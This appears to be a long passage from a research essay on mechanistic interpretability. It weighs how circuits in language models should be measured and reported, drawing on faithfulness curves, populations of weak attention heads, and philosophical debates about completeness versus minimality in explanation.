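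A component may also look weak because most searches average each edge's score over all the prompts. A component that contributes 1 nat on one prompt in ten and nothing on the others has an average of 0.1 nats, the same as d1. Removing d1 reduces performance slightly on every prompt, whereas removing this component reduces it a lot on a few. A circuit that leaves out both kinds may still pass an 80% test, so researchers should check how a component's effect varies between prompts before treating it as weak.

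### Why faithfulness can fall when edges are added

Adding edges to a circuit often doesn't bring it closer to the full model on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, on one agreement prompt rose from 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges to about 80 as the circuit grew.

Part of the explanation is that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by accident. Suppose three components contribute 1.2, −1.1 and 0.9 nats, for a total of 1. A search that adds the largest effects first starts with an F of 1.2, close to the full model's value of 1. Adding the second component lowers F to 0.1, and adding the third brings it to 1. The two-component circuit contains more of the mechanism but matches the model less well, because the one-component circuit omits two effects that nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues make the same point about functions, which can be equal at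 one input and differ everywhere else.

This can produce an unfaithfulness as high as 80 only if F's denominator, the full model's own change in score, is also very small. The score here was a difference between two probabilities, so a circuit's score can differ from the model's by at most 2, and the model's own change must have been 0.025 or less. Wu and colleagues also found across prompts that unfaithfulness was worst where the model's score barely changed, and that the absolute errors there were usually small.

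They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts on which the model barely responds cannot dominate. For single prompts, they propose pessimistic unfaithfulness, the worst value found at a given circuit size or any larger one. A circuit then scores well only if the larger circuits also do.

Averaging over many prompts helps but does not remove the problem. On Elimadi's 200 prompts, the robust version's F reached 0.97 with 2,000 edges and fell to 0.92 with 4,000. Under the pessimistic rule, which requires F to stay above 0.95, the robust version needs 8,000 edges instead of 2,000. The standard version still needs 16,000, so its circuit is twice as large as the robust version's instead of eight times as large.

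### Whether a bend marks a boundary in the network

If the curve rose steeply and then levelled off, the bend might be a natural place to stop. Kervadec and colleagues report such a bend in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of several thousand short Wikipedia passages, they started at the model's output, repeatedly added the connected edge that carried the largest share of its node's input, and set all the other edges to zero.

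The error fell steeply as the circuit grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, and slowly after that. About 0.1% of the edges was typically enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. Getting beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. Kervadec and colleagues call the steep part construction and the slow part refinement.

There is some evidence that these phases reflect how the models work. At a circuit size of 0.1%, about 80% of the edges came from the earlier layers. As the circuits grew, the added edges came increasingly from later layers and from attention heads. The 0.1% circuits for two random passages also shared about half of their components, far more than chance would produce. Passages that needed larger circuits in one model also tended to need them in other models.

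Where the bend falls is less convincing, because it depends on how the edges are ranked. Kervadec and colleagues rank them by the size of the signal they carry, not by its effect on the output. When Mueller and colleagues tested an adapted version of the method this ranking builds on, its CMD for IOI in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.83, worse than the 0.74 of a random ranking. The best gradient-based methods scored 0.01. The two tests differ in many ways, but a better ranking could well move the bend to a much smaller circuit.

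Circuit size also depends on how one counts edges. Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% of edges as a rule of thumb for the smallest reasonably faithful circuit. They count a separate attention edge for every pair of positions in the text, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million edges on a 100-token input, and 0.1% of them is about 5,000. In Elimadi's graph, 0.1% is 32 edges, and F at that size is about −1, so the rule doesn't hold for graphs where edges are counted differently.

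A curve can bend even when no boundary separates a core of important components from the rest. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 components, the second contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first 100 components, or 1% of the network, supply 53% of the total. There is no boundary after them, since the 101st component contributes 99% as much as the 100th. Yet on a linear scale, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, as if there were one. On a logarithmic scale for size, the curve is nearly straight, because each tenfold increase in size adds about 23 percentage points.

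In one of Kervadec and colleagues' own measurements, once a circuit has recovered about 10% of the probability, each further equal gain multiplies the number of edges by about the same factor. The trend shows no obvious break at 1% of the edges, where the error curve bends. They take this as a sign that many fairly independent paths each add a little, which would make the paths similar to the toy network's d's.

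In the toy network, the bend after c is real, because effects drop from 1 nat to 0.1 with nothing in between. Researchers can look for such gaps directly by sorting the effects by size. A gap that appeared in the same place under different scores and ablations would be much better evidence of a boundary than a bend in one curve.

The long flat stretch in Elimadi's standard version is harder to dismiss as an effect of measurement. The robust version went through the same tests on the same prompts and has no such stretch, so the two networks must differ in some way. The standard version may spread the last tenth of the behaviour over many more edges. But researchers have also linked adversarial training to gradients that are easier to interpret, so the gradient-based search may rank the robust version's edges more accurately. Ranking the edges in both versions by the measured effect of ablating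 each one would help distinguish these explanations.

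## Describing many weak components as one population

If we treat the sum of the toy network's ten d's as one component, D, four terms account for the whole margin: a + b + c + D = 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10.

Replacing the d's with D abstracts them rather than eliminating them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of simplified causal models for interpretability, builds these models from three operations. Marginalisation removes variables and links their causes directly to their effects. A variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the full list of their values. A value merge then treats some of those values as the same.

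D requires a variable merge and a value merge. If each d is either working or ablated, the ten d's have 1,024 possible combinations, which the sum reduces to eleven totals. The explanation still includes the 1 nat but no longer shows which d's supply it. Strevens's optimizing procedure would also merge a, b and c into the sum, whereas this description keeps these strong components separate.

### When the individual contributions stop mattering

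Merging the d's is safe if the margin depends on them only through their total. This is conditional irrelevance, which Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, defines by what would happen under interventions. The individual d's are conditionally irrelevant to the margin, given D, if:

- changing D changes the margin;
- changing individual d's can change the margin;
- once D is fixed, changing the d's in any way that keeps D the same leaves the margin the same.

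The toy network meets all three conditions. Ablating d1 lowers the margin by 0.1, but if we raise d1 to 0.3 and lower d2 to −0.1, D is still 1 and the margin is still 10. Woodward points out that this requires every combination of parts with the same total to have the same effect. It is not enough for several combinations to produce that total.

The condition fails if one of the d's does something besides adding to the total. Suppose c contributes its 1 nat only when d1 is active. If we set d1 to 0 and raise d2 to 0.2, D is still 1, but the margin falls to 9. D alone could not explain the change.

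It can also fail if the total weights the parts wrongly. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study this problem in economics and epidemiology, where researchers often treat a sum, such as years of education, as a single cause. Let the total be A = Σ αⱼAⱼ and the parts' joint effect on the outcome be Σ βⱼAⱼ. Raising A by one unit has the same effect however we do it only if there is a single number τ such that

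βⱼ = τ αⱼ for every part j.

For education, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises future wages as much as an extra year of high school. Otherwise, an extra year of education has no single effect.

Total cholesterol is a real example of this failure. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some trials found that raising total cholesterol through diet increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines LDL, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) illustrates this with a simple model in which the same total gives a 90% chance of the bad outcome if it consists of LDL and a 10% chance if it consists of HDL.

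The toy network's D passes Tsao and colleagues' test with τ = 1 only because we measured each d by its effect on the margin, which makes the result almost true by definition. A more interesting test for a real network is whether a total measured another way, such as by the strength of a signal inside the network, also predicts the effect.

Whether the individual values matter also depends on what we want to explain. D explains why the margin is 10 but not what would happen if we ablated d1, since d1 could have many different values when D is 1. Woodward makes a similar point about a pigeon that pecks when it sees red, when someone tickles it, or when someone stimulates its brain. Combining these causes into one variable would lose the information that a blindfold blocks only the first.

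Woodward claims only that the shorter explanation is no worse, for that explanandum, than a detailed one we could actually write out. He also allows weaker versions of conditional irrelevance, which may hold for almost all values of the parts or only within a certain range. Researchers can realistically hope to find only these weaker versions in a language model.

### A lookup with about ninety readers

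In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a simple form of it in three models with three to four billion parameters. Their prompts list up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label word. For example, pleasant sentences might be labeled "foo" and complaints "bar". The model then labels a new sentence. Most of the results below are for Qwen3-4B.

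On this account, the model turns its prompt into a lookup table. Each label token holds a value, which is the label, and a key, which is the class of the sentence before it. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy that class into the label token. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored keys and copy out the matching labels. Another two dozen heads, called brakes, suppress whichever label came last.

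Some steps are concentrated in a few heads. For example, two heads carry 40% of the information about the new sentence's class. The writing and reading steps are spread across many more heads. No single writer carries more than 5% of the effect, while the top twenty together carry 64% to 92%. Removing six named writers has no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. By itself, that result would be weak evidence that writing is spread out, since we would expect the same if the six heads were not writers.

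The evidence for the readers is clearer. Removing the most important reader lowers the margin by only 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers at once lowers it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads raises it by 0.02.

Gao and Gao attribute the large numbers of heads to the limited output of each one. No head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so an answer of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. If the 1.3 nats is a difference between two prompts, four heads could be enough, because a head can change its contribution by 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads account for half of such a difference and 46 account for 80%.

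This explains why one head is not enough, but not why there are ninety readers. The limit applies only to what a head adds directly, and about two thirds of the readers' effect passes through later components first. If weak output were the only reason for having so many readers, amplifying a few should make up for losing the rest. Gao and Gao tested this with twenty readers. Removing seventeen worsened performance by 0.89 nats on prompts with the labels "quil" and "zorp". Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the damage only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made performance worse. They infer that the seventeen carry information that the three lack, but they don't explain why training distributed the work across so many readers.

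Two of their other experiments come close to testing conditional irrelevance. In one, replacing an example sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, while replacing it with a sentence of the opposite class changed it by 2.87 nats. So once the class is fixed, the other details of the sentence hardly affect the answer.

In the other experiment, the writers' combined output was a single direction in the model's internal state, so a natural population-level variable was the total amount of that direction. In SmolLM3-3B, adding a fixed amount at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, but dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount changed these figures to 0.20 and 0.69. The total is therefore not enough to predict the effect, and a good description of the writers must also include how their output is distributed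 across layers. *Autonomy generalised*, which develops Woodward's idea, allows for such mixed cases, in which some lower-level details still matter after we fix the higher-level facts and others don't.

### Testing the named heads on their own

Gao and Gao also tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, the three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed. To test faithfulness, they kept 67 named heads and the late blocks of neurons, and replaced the output of every other head. They did this only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The test therefore leaves the stored keys and values unchanged and covers only how the model reads them.

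Keeping the named heads and replacing the others with their averages over ordinary text reduced the margin on "quil" and "zorp" prompts from 1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads instead gave −0.83, and keeping none gave −0.82. The test therefore could not distinguish the named heads from any others, so the drop does not show that the circuit failed. Gao and Gao think replacing about a thousand heads with such unusual values pushed the model into a state its later layers had never processed.

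The test became informative when they took the replacement values from prompts with the same two labels. By then they had tested the remaining heads one at a time and added 12 of them, for a total of 79. They later added another 110. The table gives the change in margin when each ablated head takes its output from another such prompt. It also gives faithfulness (F), counting the model with no heads kept as fully ablated.

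| Heads kept | Change, "foo"/"bar" | F | Change, "quil"/"zorp" | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.65 | 0.06 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | 0.59 | −0.47 | 0.51 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | 2.29 | +1.26 | 2.33 |

The 79 heads clearly do better than a random set, but they fall well short of the 80% that many researchers require. The 189 heads do better than the full model, and Gao and Gao call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But the larger circuit is less faithful by Wang and colleagues' measure. Its margin differs from the full model's by 0.89 nats on "foo" and "bar" prompts, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit. The heads that the larger circuit omits mostly reduce the margin, so a full explanation of the margin would have to include them, at least as a group.

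The choice of replacement values can change the direction of the error. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took the replacement values from the same prompt with a different pair of labels. The 79-head circuit then scored 0.49 nats above the full model on "foo" and "bar" prompts, but the corrected score is 0.28 nats below it.

They test completeness mainly by checking whether sets of heads chosen on one sample of prompts have the same effect on a fresh sample. This is useful, but it does not compare the circuit with the model when the same components are removed from both, as Wang and colleagues' criterion does. They also ran a test closer to the removal test on a version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions. Removing the 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00 nats on the two kinds of prompt, almost exactly as much as removing every head.

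Gao and Gao's account differs from the usual sparse circuit in how it treats minimality. No single reader or brake is necessary, so a rule that drops every head the model can do without would drop all of them. Wang and colleagues' more lenient criterion might keep some, but Gao and Gao did not apply it. Instead of listing a minimal set of heads, they describe each population by the direction it reads or writes. They recommend stating, for each step of a mechanism, whether a few heads perform it or many heads contribute to a sum.

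Some behaviours depend on so few components that they don't need to be described as the work of a population. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that a small set of heads carries the information a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Often one head accounts for more than half of the effect, and in Pythia-1B all but two are negligible. Grouping those heads into a population would hide how unevenly they contribute, which is the most useful fact about them.

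### What a population might conceal

Showing that a population has a specific job is the best answer to the objection that "population" is just a name for whatever researchers have failed to understand. Gao and Gao did this for the readers by examining the two heads that encode the new sentence's class. About 64% of what those heads write lies in directions the readers use for matching, compared with 4% for a random set of directions of the same dimension.

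They also tried a word-parity task, which the model cannot learn from examples. When they wrote the class direction into the model's internal state by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Random directions had a smaller effect. Researchers can therefore use the population-level description to change the model's behavior, which would be hard to explain if the description were an empty label.

The criticism does apply to the early layers. Of the 640 heads there, 636 change the margin by less than 0.02 nats when removed alone at the final position. Removing all the unnamed heads together lowers the margin by 0.16 to 0.29 nats. Gao and Gao found no shared function for these heads and call them a substrate, not a part of the circuit. Calling them a population would add nothing to the statement that many heads each contribute a little.

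A population may also combine parts that do different things. Suppose d1 to d5 each contribute 0.1 nats on one prompt and 0.2 on another, while d6 to d10 each contribute 0.1 nats on the first and nothing on the second. The total, D, is 1 nat on both prompts, but ablating d1 to d5 costs 0.5 nats on the first and 1 nat on the second, so we would need two variables instead of one.

Comparisons with random sets don't rule this out, because a group of heads with several useful jobs would also beat a random group. Gao and Gao separate readers from brakes, which avoids adding up opposite effects, but the readers still differ from one another. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels makes one strong reader pay less attention to the stored labels, but not two others. Membership also depends on the task. Many heads that barely matter for made-up labels help to copy labels that are meaningful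 words, such as "animal" and "food".

Part of the difficulty may come from treating heads as the basic parts. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it served, excluding the attention that heads place on a default position when they have nothing to read. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

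*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead divided a model's weights into learned subcomponents and found that those in the attention layers typically span several heads. The paper treats this as only indirect evidence that the computations are also spread across heads. If they are, some populations of weak heads may be a few strong components split across heads. This would be a new form of Franklin-Hall's problem of choosing the parts, which a population-level description cannot solve.

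The description can also overfit the data. Anyone who ranks hundreds of heads by their effect on the same prompts will find some that look important by chance. Gao and Gao guard against this by choosing the heads on one sample of prompts and measuring their joint effect on another. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head among the 288 they tested changes the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Yet removing the 24 that rank highest as brakes raises it by 1.90 nats on fresh prompts, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads, a difference too large to be due to chance alone.

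However, the fresh prompts come from the same pools of sentences as the original ones, so they do not test whether the description holds more widely. Its limits are clearer from a formula that Gao and Gao fitted to each reader, which predicts the reader's attention to matching labels from the number of labels in the prompt. The formula's constants came from prompts with twelve examples. In Qwen3-4B, its median error was 0.07 on prompts with one example per label and 0.15 on prompts with eighteen examples, where it overestimated the attention of more than 90% of the heads.

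## Whether the two norms still conflict once the question is fixed

The total for a population answers some questions about a network and leaves others open, and so does a short list of strong components. Perhaps completeness and minimality conflict only while the question is vague. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Completeness requires all the detail relevant to a stated contrast.
2. A detail is relevant to a contrast if it makes a difference to which of the alternatives occurs.
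3. Minimality, as Strevens defends it, requires all the difference-makers and nothing else.

If these are true, both norms select the same content once someone has fixed the contrast.

### Whether the norms select the same components

Completeness has excluded irrelevant detail from the start. Craver wrote in his 2007 book, quoted by Baumgartner and Casini, that good constitutive explanations "describe all and only" the relevant components, activities and organisation. But he was thinking of a phenomenon with many aspects, and when a phenomenon has enough aspects, nearly everything is relevant to it. His standard excludes d1 only when the question is narrow, such as why the toy network's margin is 10 rather than 2 or less.

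The premise about relevance fits badly with Craver's mutual manipulability test. The test counts any change, so d1 passes it whatever the contrast. Krickel and colleagues therefore treat constitutive relevance as necessary but not sufficient for explanatory relevance. For example, they ask why a signal passes from one group of neurons to another rather than stopping. The mechanisms that pass the signal on may differ from those that don't in the number, size and wiring of their cells, but the proposed answer includes only the fact that the neurons are synchronised, meaning that the receiving cells become excitable at the same frequency as the sending cells fire.

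Siegel and Craver give mechanists another reason to want a stricter test. Suppose a brain region becomes active when people complete a memory from a cue, removing it abolishes the ability, and stimulating it makes people report complete memories. All of this can be true even if the region does none of the remembering. It may be active because it lies downstream of the region that does, removing it may cause swelling in that neighbouring region, and the stimulation may spread there too.

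When relevance is tied to a contrast, the two norms pick out the same components in the toy network. For example, when the question is why the margin is at least 9 rather than less, the minimal blocking sets, whose ablation would bring the margin below 9, together include all thirteen components. Strevens's eliminative procedure can leave two lists, one with c and the other with the ten d's, and together these also include all thirteen.

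The match holds for any network with a monotonic faithfulness test. Suppose x belongs to a subset-minimal circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves a network that passes, and ablating x as well makes it fail. Any subset of those ablations that still makes it fail must include x, because otherwise the whole circuit would remain and the network would pass. So x also belongs to a minimal blocking set. The converse holds by the same reasoning.

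But Strevens needs only one of the two lists for an explanation, so the word "all" in the third premise is wrong. For him, a, b and c can be a complete explanation even though d1 appears on the other list. Craver and Kaplan would consider adding d1 an improvement, while Strevens would consider d1 a surplus premise. The argument therefore shows that both norms select from the same set of components, but they may still require different numbers of them.

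The difference shrinks if both sides allow abstraction. No single component is missing from every network with a margin below 9, so Kohár and Krickel's procedure needs a more abstract difference. In each of those networks, the contributions sum to less than 9. After weakening, Strevens's procedure gives the same answer, that the actual contributions sum to at least 9.

### What they still disagree about

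Three disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same contrast.

- Effects come in degrees, but both tests give a yes or a no. For a margin of exactly 10, both keep every d. Strevens may then drop the d's to gain generality and holds that understanding loses nothing. Craver and Kaplan would call the same omission a loss of explanatory force, though perhaps a convenient one.
- The norms may stop at different depths. Strevens ranks explanations that reach down to physics highest, whereas Siegel and Craver leave open whether a constitutive explanation has a correct level at which to stop. Kohár and Krickel would stop at the points where an intervention produces the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues concede that this may depend on the available tools, so new software could change the right depth without any change in the network.
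- Neither norm requires the demonstration of irrelevance that Batterman and Rice want. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, complains that accounts of mechanism ask for all the relevant features without specifying how to show that an explanation has them. He proposes using simulations to test whether the known parts are sufficient. Running a circuit alone is a similar test, but it does not show that the omitted parts are irrelevant, since at a margin of 9 the d's can replace c.

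### Choosing a score means choosing a question

These disagreements are narrower than most arguments about circuit size, which often come from different scores. Besides logit difference, researchers use accuracy, which records only whether the model ranks the right answer first, and KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities in the full model, P, with those in the circuit, Q:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

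It is 0 when the two agree on every possible output x. In the toy network, where A and B are the only answers, requiring 99% recovery gives very different circuits.

| Score | Question | Smallest circuit at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Why does the network pick A rather than B? | any one component |
| KL divergence | Why does it give A and B these probabilities? | a |
| Logit difference | Why is the margin 10 rather than 0? | a, b, c and any nine d's |

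Three researchers could publish circuits of 1, 1 and 12 components and argue over whether to include weak components, when in fact they had asked different questions.

A score can also fail to register a component that has a strong effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers generally recommend logit difference partly because it is unaffected by components that promote both answers equally. Suppose the toy network has a third possible answer, C, and a component e that raises the logits of A and B by 3 nats each. With e working, A is 3 nats ahead of C and has a probability of about 95%. Without e, A and C tie, and the probability of A falls to about 50%. The margin between A and B is 10 nats either way, so e is irrelevant to the logit difference even though it greatly changes the probability that the network answers A.

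*IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method for finding circuits and scores them differently depending on the task. For IOI, a larger logit difference counts as better, which rewards a circuit for leaving out heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. For two other tasks, a smaller KL divergence from the full model counts as better, which penalises that kind of omission. The IOI score therefore suits the question of how the model can do the task, while the KL score suits the question of how it produces its actual outputs.

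Wu and colleagues repeated their experiments with KL divergence as the score and reached much the same conclusions as with differences in logits or probabilities. But Bayat Makou and colleagues report that on IOI, different combinations of ablation method and score detect different incomplete sets of heads, and no single combination recovers the whole published circuit.

The prompts are part of the question too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs. It also separates behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations at each layer. As an explanation of the original toy network, the retrained one, in which c supplies what the d's contributed,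 gives the same margin but misdescribes eleven of the thirteen components. Weak components matter far more to someone who asks about the steps than to someone who asks only about the output.

### Who chooses, and what keeps the choice honest

Nothing in a network makes one of these questions the right one, so researchers may choose any of them if they state their choice. Choosing after seeing the results is a problem, because someone who wanted a small circuit could try several scores and publish the most flattering one. They could also choose the evaluation method this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, which lets the circuit use connections that the search never identified.

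Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop shared guidelines for catching such problems. They illustrate the idea with an invented audit of a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The study's data, ablations and baselines are sound, but it measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recompute the results as a logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the study's central claim.

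That verdict is premature because component e would produce exactly this pattern, by raising the probability of A without affecting the margin over B. The auditors are right to disregard such a component if the medical model must choose between two labels, but a hospital would want to know about it if the model can output any word. Lan and colleagues' example is weaker than their general advice, which is to match the metric to the hypothesis.

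They also recommend registering metrics in advance, reporting thresholds, and repeating the analysis with other metrics, ablations, seeds and prompts. Registration stops people from picking the most favorable of five scores afterwards, but not from registering a lenient metric. Repeating the analysis is the stronger safeguard, since a circuit that looks good only by accuracy will look bad by logit difference.

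Their treatment of minimality shows how exact a guideline has to be. In the main text, a circuit is minimal if removing any single component makes it match the model less well. The full set of thirteen components in the toy network meets this condition for the margin of 10. In an appendix, they instead tell researchers to remove components as long as performance falls by no more than a preset tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.5 nats in total, five of the d's can be removed. If it is 0.5 nats for each removal, all ten can be removed, which lowers performance by 1 nat in total.

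Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and checks it against ten requirements for minimal-circuit claims. An example explanation of IOI met eight. It did not report results from several random seeds or explore ties in the pruning. Such ties can matter a great deal (the toy network has 252 tied circuits at 95%). The tool checks whether the text offers evidence, not whether the evidence is sound, and none of the ten requirements covers whether the score fits the question.

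### Virtues, principles and purposes

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose judging explanations by their virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They count usefulness for a practical task only as one kind of fruitfulness, which is success on data that was not available when the explanation was made.

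They accept that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and recommend explanations that can't be improved in one without losing some of the other. Many circuits still meet that standard. The choice also depends on whether simplicity is measured by the number of entities or the length of the description. A circuit of a, b and c has far fewer entities than one with all thirteen components, but its description is only slightly shorter, because the d's can be covered by the phrase "and ten others at 0.1 each". A thousand weak components with a thousand different values would be complex by either measure.

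One of their formulas goes further and suggests how much a component must contribute to earn its place. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. Suppose that measured margins scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and that naming a component costs 5 units of complexity. Starting from a, b and c, adding d1 pays for itself after 53 measurements. Adding the last d, when the other nine are already there, takes 1,000. A single term for all ten, at the same cost of 5, pays after only 10. So the formula favours describing the d's as a population when data are scarce, but the verdict on individual d's depends on how many measurements someone has made, and the costs are still a matter of choice.

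It is also doubtful that simplicity makes an account of a network more likely to be true. Training does not obviously favour mechanisms with few parts, and Lan and colleagues warn against a bias towards elegant algorithms. A short explanation may be easier to test and use, but the d's exist even if leaving them out would be more convenient.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take their principles from the history of neuroscience. They ask researchers to specify the explanandum precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation an explanation must capture, and to treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis that evidence from neighbouring levels can overturn. They also distinguish a component's causal relevance from its role. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but permanent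 damage to that region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor measure of what the silenced region does.

For weak components, the most useful principle is to look for what stays the same. Algorithms sometimes persist across training and model size while the components that implement them change. Comparing training runs would therefore show whether a weak head belongs in a general explanation or only in an explanation of one network. The principles do not provide a cut-off, so researchers could follow all of them and still disagree about whether to set it at 90% or 95%.

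The purpose of an explanation can narrow down what it should include. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) rejects the assumption that shorter explanations are always better and ties what to include to the decision the listener faces. In one example, Bob finds his milk carton emptier than he left it and knows that Charlie, Dana or both must have drunk from it. If both did, an answer that names only Charlie is too short if Bob wants everyone responsible to pay, but it is enough if he only wants to know whether to confront Charlie.

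Ruling out a behaviour requires the most complete account. Disabling a, b and c removes 90% of the toy network's margin, but the d's still favour A by 1 nat, which gives A a probability of 73%. Anyone who wanted to stop the network from answering A would also have to disable the d's and search for backups.

However, a guarantee does not always require a description of every weak component, because a limit on their combined effect may be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proven lower bound on a model's performance. The aim is a tight bound from a short proof. In the toy network, a proven lower bound on the d's total would be enough. Such a proof comes close to the demonstration that Batterman and Rice ask for, but in 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi reported that nobody yet knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

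Editing a model is less demanding. An editor could make the network answer B without knowing about the d's, because reversing the signs of a and b would change the margin from 10 to −6. But the editor would need to know what else a and b do, since changing them could damage other behaviours. A longer list of weak contributors to this one behaviour would not show what those other effects are.

A comparison between models must use the same score, ablation and range of thresholds for each. Which components are weak matters less, since this may differ even between two training runs, but the share of the behaviour they supply is worth comparing. A network that gets 10% of its margin from weak components differs from one that gets 40% from them, even if both have the same three strong components.

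The case for a small circuit is strongest when a reader is learning how a network works, because that reader usually needs to know the strong components and what each one does. Even then, people do not always want brevity. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* cites psychological research in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms to those with fewer.

### Three ways to report a circuit

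One possible rule is to be complete first and then as short as possible. The researcher finds everything relevant to the stated contrast, then looks for the shortest description that loses none of it. For the toy network's margin of 10, that description might be the strong components plus a total for the d's. The rule stops people from omitting something before they know what it does. But because it considers length only after the account is complete, it could require listing half the edges in GPT-2 Small. Checking completeness is also hard, since nobody can test every subset of even a 26-head circuit. The rule is practical for small networks, or for contrasts coarse enough to make most components irrelevant.

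Publishing the whole curve of faithfulness against size avoids a single arbitrary threshold and is the best of the three rules for comparing models. It also makes it harder to overstate how good a small circuit is, because readers can see what the next thousand edges would have added. But the curve depends on the score and the ranking, and it shows how many weak components there are without explaining what they do.

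The weak end of a ranking may also be numerically unreliable. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports a test of 32,477 edges in GPT-2 Small, scored one at a time on IOI with a standard software library. At 32-bit precision, about 19% of the scores were either negative, which a KL divergence cannot be, or wrong by more than 10%. On another task the figure was 46%. The library still identified the 1,000 strongest edges correctly on both tasks, and another way of calculating the divergence avoided the errors. Wu and colleagues had a related problem with Pythia-160M, where rounding turned some probabilities into exact zeros and made the divergence infinite. The calculation is therefore worth checking before drawing conclusions from the tail of a published curve based on KL divergence.

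The remaining rule is to name the strong components and measure how much the rest contribute. For the toy network, this means reporting that a, b and c contribute 9 nats, and that ten other components contribute 1 nat between them and no more than 0.1 each. Such a report suits teaching and editing, and it makes clear what the circuit leaves out. It also takes far less work than explaining every weak component.

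A single figure for the remainder can mislead, though, because it doesn't show whether the circuit has backups. Researchers should therefore report both how far the named circuit falls short of the full model and how much of the behaviour survives without it. In the thirteen-component network, both figures are 1 nat. For the circuit {A} in the two-head network, where B is a backup, they are 0 and 4 nats, and the difference shows that the parts do not simply add up. Since removing a whole circuit can miss some backups, anyone using the report to rule out a behaviour would still have to remove parts of the circuit separately.
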